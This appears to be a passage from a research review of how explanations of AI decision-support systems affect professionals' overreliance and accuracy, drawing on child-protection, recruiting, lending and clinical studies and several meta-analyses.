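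Other faults are visible only to someone with the right knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a vegan patient. A counterfactual shows that his risk would not be high if he were not vegan. This seems plausible, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But the patient has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and is more likely to have too much iron than too little. A clinician who knew this would realise that the usual reason, low iron, does not apply. She still could not dismiss the prediction, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness.

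Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find clerical errors. Suppose a bank rejects a mortgage application because it recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. The applicant would notice the mistake if the bank told her that a ratio below 40% would have been enough and she knew hers was 30%. But the bank might instead tell her that she would have been approved with more savings, which wouldn't reveal the error. Showing her the record would be simpler and more reliable.

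Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own choice, with help from a case worker who knows the field. The limit would make it harder to reconstruct the model or extract private data from it. A recruiter could run the same tests before making a decision. If she suspected that the software undervalued foreign degrees, she could change only an applicant's university and compare the results. She would need less proof than someone challenging a final decision, because an odd result that could not overturn a rejection may still justify reading the applicant's file more carefully.

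### Facts outside the model

Researchers have had a rare chance to study how professionals respond to mistaken scores in real cases at child-protection hotlines. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced software that gives most cases a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare services. The screeners can also consult those records, and they know what the caller said, which the model does not use.

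The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed incorrect values into the model, including zeros where the records showed otherwise. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores the screeners saw with recalculated ones. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those whose score was too low for investigation, compared with around 30% of the rest. The additional investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

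The software also marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They overruled it more often when it was wrong, but they still investigated 57% of the cases it had marked by mistake, compared with 66% of all marked cases. At lower displayed scores, there was less evidence that screeners corrected scores that were too high.

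Because the study was retrospective, it can't show what the screeners noticed. They may have given more weight to a worrying call or to the correct records without ever recognising that a score was wrong. They had also learned to do the job without the software, so newcomers might be less willing to disagree with it.

The screeners could tell that some recommendations were wrong without any explanation, since the software displayed only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have helped the screeners discover the fault, but could also have discouraged them from looking at the original records.

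*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another American county, which suggests that professionals can usefully combine a score with their own information. Teams of social workers had access to a risk score for a random selection of reported families, with a total sample of 4,681. Children in the selected families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to information it did not cover, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

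Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the score would have done alone, though no group in the trial followed the score automatically. The trial tested access to a score, so it provides no evidence about explanations.

Professionals need to know what a score already includes before they add their own knowledge to it. A screener who raises her risk estimate because of a parent's criminal record may be counting that record twice. According to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), staff in Allegheny County had little or no opportunity to learn about the software or how to work with it. In other interviews, screeners were unsure which information the model had.

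A list of the model's inputs would help a professional see which facts the model lacks, but it may not lead to better decisions. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues asked 664 people recruited online to predict house prices with help from a model that lacked some of the facts. Reminders about the missing facts made participants more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgement, but did not make them more accurate.

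### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Knowing how the model reached that answer is usually not enough.

Finding a way through a large maze can take a long time, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. Fok and Weld compare this with a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. A quotation from a reliable source can also make an answer easy to check. For example, one sentence from a trusted biography is enough to verify where Einstein was born. But highlighting the most positive phrases in a film review does not show that the critic liked the film, because the rest of the review may be damning.

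If people can verify every answer, even a system that is usually wrong can help them. Suppose a system is right 10% of the time and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If she accepts its correct answers and works out the rest herself, her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and classify each by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in all five results where the explanation allowed verification, and in three of the other 24. In those three, they also did so without explanations, when they saw only the AI's answers and its confidence. This pattern supports the argument, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so it is not an independent test.

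They give two reasons why other explanations fail. A model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and then nothing looks wrong. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, as may have happened with the vegan patient. Someone who notices the bad reason may reject the correct answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to work out the case herself.

Rankings are especially hard to verify because they involve comparisons. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They expect that showing people the route to the recommended exit would not help much, because they would also need the shortest routes to the other two. A recruiter likewise can't verify that an applicant is the best by reading only that applicant's file.

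For many professional decisions, nobody can verify the right answer at the time. Two borrowers may have identical files, yet one repays and the other defaults. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether a person followed the adviser who was more likely to be right, regardless of the outcome. A recruiter can verify a candidate's licence or grades but not who will do the job best, so an explanation can help her check only part of the recommendation.

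Fok and Weld also consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision, because even an unfaithful explanation can help someone confirm that an answer is right. That may be true while the recruiter is deciding whom to invite, but if she later has to tell a rejected applicant how the software affected the decision, she will also need a faithful explanation.

### The cost of checking

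People may not check an answer even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

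Researchers tested this idea in five experiments with a total of 731 people recruited online. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. Some also saw an explanation, usually the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

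| What the researchers varied | What they found |
|---|---|
| The size of the maze, with and without a highlighted route | The route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares), but not noticeably in small (10 × 10) or medium ones (25 × 25). |
| Whether the route was highlighted or written out ("left, up, right") | Overreliance was higher with written directions, which were no better than having no explanation. |
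| How obvious the AI's mistake was | When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. |
| The bonus for each correct answer, $0.01 or $0.50 | The larger bonus reduced overreliance. |
| How much pay participants would give up for an explanation | They gave up more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow. |

The first two results fit the theory particularly well. In a small maze, people could find the exit about as easily as they could check the AI's route, so the route saved them little effort. In a large maze, the route saved them a lot of effort, but only if they didn't have to translate written directions into movements. The third result came from an exploratory experiment in which very few people saw the blue route.

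These experiments are the best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking easier than doing the task. Their main limitation is that the researchers designed the explanations to be perfect, so every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake, whereas B's false grade looked like any other grade. The participants were also paid online workers solving puzzles, with little at stake. A recruiter has more reason to get the answer right, but she may have only a few minutes for each file.

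Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that explanations such as Shapley values do not necessarily show whether a prediction is right. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says developers have few methods that make checking much easier than doing the task, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some." One such method for the recruiter might be a link from B's grade to the relevant page of the transcript. The maze experiments did not test this, but they suggest that such a link would help her catch the mistake more than a more precise attribution would.

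## How overreliance is measured and what pooled studies find

The maze experiments measured overreliance directly by counting the wrong suggestions participants accepted. Many other studies report how often people agreed with the AI, how much they trusted it or how many decisions they got right. Any of these figures can rise while people accept more wrong advice.

### The four outcomes

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and a person either follows or overrides it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) use terms from earlier research to name the four combinations.

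| | The person follows the advice | The person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding (underreliance) |
| The advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence (overreliance) | Corrective overriding |

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each review the same 100 applicants. Software recommends inviting or rejecting each one, and 80 of its recommendations are right. Because there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer.

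| Recruiter | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Agreement with the software | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Ben | 70 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Carla | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68% |

Anna accepts every recommendation. Ben catches half of the mistakes but also rejects ten good recommendations, so he ends up no more accurate than Anna. Carla rejects a fifth of the recommendations at random. An employer that looked only at accuracy would rate Anna and Ben equally and miss that Anna never disagrees with the software. Ben and Carla agree with the software equally often, so an employer that looked only at agreement would miss that Carla's overrides make her decisions worse.

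Trust ratings are a weak guide to behaviour. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in an AI system followed its advice more often, but the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report less trust. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A low rating can therefore come from someone who is checking the advice properly.

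### Whether the advice changed the decision

A recruiter who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without the software. To account for this, many experiments ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, then ask for a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the first answer differed from the advice, because agreement from the start doesn't clearly show reliance on the AI.

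*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out two measures of this kind, which Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

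Higher scores are better for both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Suppose someone starts with the wrong answer in 20 cases where the AI is right, and corrects 15 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 0.75. If she starts with the right answer in 10 cases where the AI is wrong, and keeps it in only 4, her relative self-reliance is 0.4. These scores show that she makes good use of correct advice but also gives in too easily when the advice is wrong.

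An explanation can improve one measure and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that participants whose explanations included examples adopted correct advice more often than those whose explanations only listed features, but kept their own correct answers less often than those who received no explanation. Both differences were statistically significant but imprecisely estimated. The fall in relative self-reliance, for instance, could have been anywhere from 1% to about 25%.

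These measures suit some jobs better than others. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice. Jobindex's recruiters see the suggested candidates before they start searching, so they have no first answer to compare with their final one. The measures also leave out cases where the person and the AI independently make the same mistake, although a good explanation might have helped the person notice the mistake.

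### The same advice with and without an explanation

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to give two groups the same advice and explain it to only one of them. If the comparison group gets no advice, any improvement may come from the advice rather than the explanation.

Mishra and colleagues made the right comparison in a study of 240 participants, who judged the prices of used cars. An AI assessed each car's photographs and technical specifications separately, then combined the two assessments into a single recommendation. Some participants saw only the combined recommendation, while others also saw the separate assessments. Within each group, some also read an explanation.

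Participants given explanations were more accurate but no better at recognising wrong advice. They followed the AI's advice more often whether it was right or wrong, and it was right 75% of the time. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation from such a system. They gain 7.5 points of accuracy from right advice and lose 2.5 from wrong advice, so their accuracy rises by 5 points even though they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

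The separate assessments had a similar effect. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments based on the photographs and the specifications agreed, but seeing that they disagreed did not change participants' decisions. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right.

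### When overriding helps

A professional who reviews AI advice improves on it only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong recommendations she corrects, and *r* the share of right recommendations she rejects. Her accuracy is then

$$p(1-r) + (1-p)c$$

If she followed every recommendation, her accuracy would be *p*. Reviewing them therefore helps only if

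$$(1-p)c > pr \qquad\text{or}\qquad r < \frac{c(1-p)}{p}$$

The following table assumes that she corrects half of the mistakes among 1,000 recommendations.

| Share of advice that is right | Mistakes she corrects | Right advice she can reject before accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 of 200 | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| 90% | 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| 95% | 25 of 50 | 25 of 950 (2.6%) |
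| 99% | 5 of 10 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

Ben is exactly at the limit in the first row. As software improves, a reviewer whose skill has not changed can go from improving the results to making them worse. For example, a reviewer who corrects half of the system's mistakes and rejects 5% of its correct advice raises accuracy from 80% to 86% with the weaker system, but lowers it from 95% to about 93% with the stronger one.

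The condition also shows how well she must tell right advice from wrong. If the system is right 80% of the time, she must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 95%, she must be more than 19 times as likely. An explanation that makes her more suspicious of every recommendation would not help.

Knowing which cases are doubtful can help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested several AI systems that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more likely participants using the AI were to be more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone.

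In some fields, AI is far more accurate than the professionals who might review its advice. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 complex cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

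Suppose a physician reviewed the system's diagnoses in 1,000 complex cases, of which 832 would be right and 168 wrong. If she noticed half of the wrong ones, she would still have to find the correct diagnosis in those 84 cases. At the physicians' average rate of 36.1%, she would find about 30, so she would lower the overall accuracy if she rejected more than 30 of the 832 right diagnoses, or 3.6%. Her real success rate could be higher or lower, because the cases the system gets wrong may not be the ones physicians get wrong. The study also used simulated consultations, and it compared physicians with the system, which doesn't show how many of the system's mistakes they would catch.

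Mistakes rarely do equal harm, though the arithmetic so far assumes they do. A missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up scan. If accepting a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a professional who catches half the mistakes of a system that is right 95% of the time can reject up to 13% of its right recommendations and still reduce the total harm.

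A system with high average accuracy can also do badly on some groups of cases. If software is right about 95% of applicants overall but only 60% of those with foreign degrees, a recruiter who corrects half of its mistakes in that group can reject up to a third of its right advice there before her decisions become less accurate than the software's. She would do better to concentrate on those files than to question recommendations at random, but she needs accuracy figures for each group, which are hard to obtain for rejected applicants.

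### What explanations add to accuracy

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them measured how many decisions people got right when choosing between set options. The results are standardised, so that studies with different tasks can be combined:

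$$\text{standardised gain} = \frac{\text{average accuracy with explanations} - \text{average accuracy in the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy}}$$

The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies between participants. If it were 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.5 standard deviations would mean 5 more correct decisions per 100.

| Comparison | Standardised gain (95% confidence interval) | The average person with explained advice does better than |
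|---|---|---|
| Explained advice and no help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | about 70% of people without help |
| Explained advice and advice alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | about 54% of people with advice alone |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | about 52% of people with advice alone |

The percentages in the last column assume that accuracy follows a bell curve, and 50% would mean no difference. The first row shows a moderate benefit, but most of it seems to come from the AI's advice. The explanation itself adds about one correct decision in 100 if the standard deviation of accuracy is 10 percentage points.

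Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance by checking whether it randomly assigned participants to groups and reported all its results. The gain over advice alone was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain was 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero.

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The gain over advice alone was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the gain for feature attributions was significant by itself, which does not establish that they work better than the other types. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), covered 14 papers and found a gain of 0.17 for counterfactuals and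 0.06 for feature attributions. The ranking of the types changed when Haag added more studies, but the overall gain stayed at 0.09.

Some explanations may be useful even though the average effect is this small. Results varied moderately between studies, and most of that variation came from a few experimental conditions. In the maze experiments, for example, explanations helped when they made the AI's answer easy to check. A company has reason to test its own explanation on its own task, but not to assume that the explanation will make decisions more accurate.

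Haag's analysis measures accuracy, not overreliance. If explanations led people to accept more right advice but also more wrong advice, as in the used-car experiment, the two effects would partly cancel out and leave a small gain in accuracy. The same could happen if people caught more mistakes but also rejected more right advice. Readers can't tell from pooled accuracy which of these occurred. The analysis also doesn't measure how useful an explanation is to a rejected applicant, who may be entitled to one even if it doesn't make the recruiter more accurate.

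Newer research on generative AI shows a similar pattern for people working with AI in general. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, using AI agents for the search, screening and data extraction. People with AI did better than people alone, by a standardised 0.53. But in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. This can happen when people reject more right advice than wrong advice, though the analysis also includes creative tasks with no recommendation to reject.

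The gain from adding AI, compared with people working alone, was larger when the AI gave an explanation. This is weak evidence that explanations help, because the comparison group had no AI. The studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues regard this part of their analysis as exploratory.

### Learning when to trust the advice

Explanations may be more useful to people who can find out whether the advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten of the studies included outcome feedback, in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

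The researchers compared the performance of people working with AI to that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A positive figure means the combination did better than either did alone.

| Condition | Number of results | Estimate (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
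| Difference between them | | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and the statistical model. The interval in the first row includes negative values, so the data do not establish that people with explanations and feedback outperform both people alone and the AI alone. There is stronger evidence that they do better than people with explanations and no feedback, although the interval for that difference reaches down to zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

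The comparison is also between different studies, since none of the 74 varied whether participants received feedback. Differences in the tasks or the AI systems may therefore account for some of the difference in results. Berger and colleagues found effects in the same direction after adjusting for other features of the studies, but they still call for experiments that test feedback directly.

The idea is plausible. A recruiter who regularly learns that the software was wrong about applicants with foreign degrees can start checking the degree whenever an explanation mentions one. Without that feedback, she may have no way to tell which unusual details suggest a mistake and which are harmless.

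Professionals often have to wait for feedback, and some never get it. A radiologist may see the biopsy result for a patient she referred but hear nothing about one she sent home. A lender learns over several years which borrowers default, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. Training staff on old cases with known outcomes could partly compensate, though the re-analysed studies did not test this.

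### Research on automation bias

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total. That total makes the evidence look broader than it is, because 9,000 of the participants were in a single experiment on identifying aeroplanes. Eleven of the 35 experiments concerned healthcare and two human resources.

The studies measured automation bias in several ways, most often by how many wrong recommendations people accepted. Others counted how often people switched to the AI's answer, or calculated the weight of advice:

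$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a loan officer first puts the risk of default at 10%, the software estimates 20% and she settles on 15%, the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. This measures how much the advice changed her estimate, but not whether she was right to change it. Because the studies they reviewed measured different things, Romeo and Conti compared the findings without calculating an average effect.

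In pooled studies, explanations often failed to reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is reliable. Complex explanations add to their workload, while very simple ones can be especially misleading when the advice is wrong. Professional experience was the most consistent protection, although experienced people also followed wrong advice. Checking recommendations thoroughly also helped.

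Three of the studies found no automation bias. Their participants mainly accepted advice that fitted what they already believed. In experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), for example, participants were more inclined to follow a low score and end a teacher's contract if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name rather than a Dutch-sounding one. An overall rate of agreement would not reveal this, so an employer would have to compare how often its staff follow the same recommendation for different groups of people.

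Romeo and Conti reviewed only journal articles and left out conference papers, where much research on people's use of AI appears. They also selected studies that focused on automation bias or overreliance, so they may have missed experiments that measured the same behaviour under another name.

### How far the experiments apply to professional work

In most of these studies, people choose between a few fixed answers. Haag's analysis does not cover ranking tasks, and it is not obvious how to apply the four outcomes to a ranked list. A recruiter who skips the third candidate and invites the fifth has partly followed the software and partly overridden it. A count of accepted recommendations would also leave out a strong applicant she never saw because the software ranked him 400th.

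The participants are another limitation. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. A novice may not know enough to recognise a bad reason, and faces few consequences for accepting it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited through online work platforms tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. Results from these participants may therefore understate how much professionals gain from the advice, but this doesn't mean professionals also gain more from the explanations.

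Researchers often use AI systems that make many mistakes, because more accurate systems would make too few to study. Berger and colleagues found that the typical experiment had about 30 cases. Over 30 cases, a system that is right 66% of the time makes about ten mistakes, while one that is right 95% of the time makes one or two, which is too few to estimate reliably how often each participant accepts wrong advice.

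The high error rate also makes overriding look more useful than it would be with a better system. Someone who corrects half of the system's mistakes can reject 26% of its right advice before doing worse than the system alone if it is 66% accurate, but only 2.6% if it is 95% accurate. Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti cite also found that reliable systems encourage people to check less. Experiments with error-prone AI could therefore underestimate how often professionals accept a reliable system's mistakes.

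Finally, the typical experiment takes place in a single session with no practice. Even among the ten studies with outcome feedback, only three examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. A recruiter may use the same software for years, and in that time she could learn its weaknesses, stop checking it or lose some of her own skill at reading applications.

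## Studies with clinicians, recruiters and fraud analysts

Professionals are harder to recruit than the novices who took part in most of the pooled experiments, so studies of professionals tend to be small. Many also give participants too little wrong advice to measure overreliance.

### Insulin doses with true and false reasons

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), He, Ying and colleagues asked eight clinicians in China to choose insulin doses in 40 cases of type 2 diabetes. Four had one to three years' experience and the other four had more. Each worked through the cases alone, then with a dose recommended by an AI system, and finally with that dose and a list of the ten factors that had influenced it most. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers compared the clinicians' doses with those of a panel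 of three specialists.

| | Alone | With the AI's dose | With the dose and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the specialists' dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Average confidence (out of 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Clinicians were significantly more accurate with a recommended dose and an explanation than without help, and most of the improvement came from the junior ones. The recommended dose alone did not significantly improve accuracy, which He and colleagues suggest may be because doctors are unwilling to use a recommendation from a black box. But adding the explanation did not significantly improve on the dose alone either. The dose reduced the average error by 0.13 units and the explanation by another 0.12, so there is no sign that the explanation helped more than the dose. Practice may also account for some of the improvement, because everyone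 saw the same cases three times and always received the explanation last.

The researchers then tested false explanations in ten cases. Without the clinicians' knowledge, they kept the recommended dose but shuffled the factors and their effects. Experts checked that the resulting explanations did not match even a rare clinical situation. The researchers scored the AI's benefit by combining accuracy and confidence. With false explanations, this benefit shrank and sometimes turned into a loss, especially for junior clinicians.

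The clinicians evidently paid attention to the explanations, since false ones would otherwise have made no difference. But the test does not measure overreliance, because the researchers changed only the explanation and kept the recommended dose the same. A clinician who rejects a sound dose because its explanation makes no sense is relying too little on the advice, though her motive is good. The score could also fall because a nonsensical explanation makes her less confident, which may be the right response.

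It is also unclear how faithful the true explanations were, because doctors reviewed them during development and the developers added rules that pushed them towards accepted medical knowledge. After these changes, the ten listed factors included 81% of those that specialists considered most important, up from 59%. In one case, a patient had received less insulin before lunch and then had higher blood glucose. The revision changed this in the explanation from a reason to lower the next dose to a reason to raise it.

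The rules changed the explanation but not the model that chose the dose. If the model did recommend less insulin in response to rising glucose, the original explanation revealed a fault that the revised one hid.

### Heat maps on medical images

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies of how clinicians judge and use explanations. Thirty-seven tested feature attributions, usually shown as heat maps on the scan. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly.

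| Outcome | Studies | Positive result | Mixed, no effect or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Clinicians generally liked the explanations, but very few studies checked whether the explanations protected them from bad advice. Some studies compared explained advice with no AI at all, which makes the results for diagnostic decisions look better than they are. The median study had ten participants, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias.

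Heat maps did less well in the larger and better-designed studies. Jin and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the heat maps prompted were wrong.

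Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour's location. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the AI's advice.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) directly tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice, using 2,760 decisions about mammograms made by 92 radiologists. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with added figures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so faults in a particular attribution method can't explain the result. In a much smaller study by Bergomi and colleagues (2025), ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong.

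In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran and colleagues tracked where physicians looked in a simulated intensive-care room with a mannequin and an experimenter playing the nurse. The physicians assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and drugs to support blood pressure for the next hour. The AI advice they received was sometimes unsafe. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. This is a problem for any safeguard that depends on people consulting the explanation when something looks wrong.

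Explanations have had mixed results in real use too. Carlile and colleagues (2020) added AI predictions with heat maps to the chest X-rays that 45 emergency physicians were already reading for signs of COVID-19. The AI was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. But Liu and colleagues (2025) reported better grading of narrowed neck arteries across three medical centres.

Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on examples or clinical concepts more promising than heat maps. In one study, 16 clinicians' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases. The review's strongest evidence for examples comes from an experiment by Mertes and colleagues (2022), in which counterfactual images outperformed heat maps on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the 118 participants had no medical expertise, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanations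 work best for clinicians.

The closest comparison between heat maps and concept-based explanations comes from two studies of prostate scans. In one, ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly because the maps often marked the wrong place. In the other, seven radiologists used interactive explanations in familiar clinical terms, and the results for understanding, trust and accuracy were better. Both studies were very small, and they differed in other ways.

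In *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed only studies with at least 30 health professionals. Of the 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. The reviewers suspect that the type of explanation accounts for some of the variation. For example, explanations of a particular decision worked better than general descriptions of the model.

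Two of the studies in the review found that explanations led clinicians to accept more correct advice, and three found that explanations were more likely to harm performance when the AI was wrong. One study found both effects, as the used-car experiment did. But another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), describes a clinician study in which explanations improved a combined measure of accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

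### Deliberately wrong advice

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues carried out one of the best-known experiments on wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

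| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare the radiologists' performance with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the same radiologists would have done without any. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they are with real products, and no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment did not test whether an explanation would have helped.

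In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Half of the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. Some clinicians also saw heat maps, which should have revealed when a biased model was using irrelevant parts of the image.

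Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. This difference was not statistically significant, so the heat maps did not clearly help. The clinicians worked from written cases online and might have noticed more with a real patient.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, where there was none. Inexperienced readers called the scans with these false alarms unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, too few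 to establish that false alarms don't affect very experienced readers.

An AI system can also mislead by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. An explanation of the AI's marks could not have helped much, because the AI had not marked these cancers. A recruiter has the same problem when an AI ranks a strong applicant near the bottom of the list.

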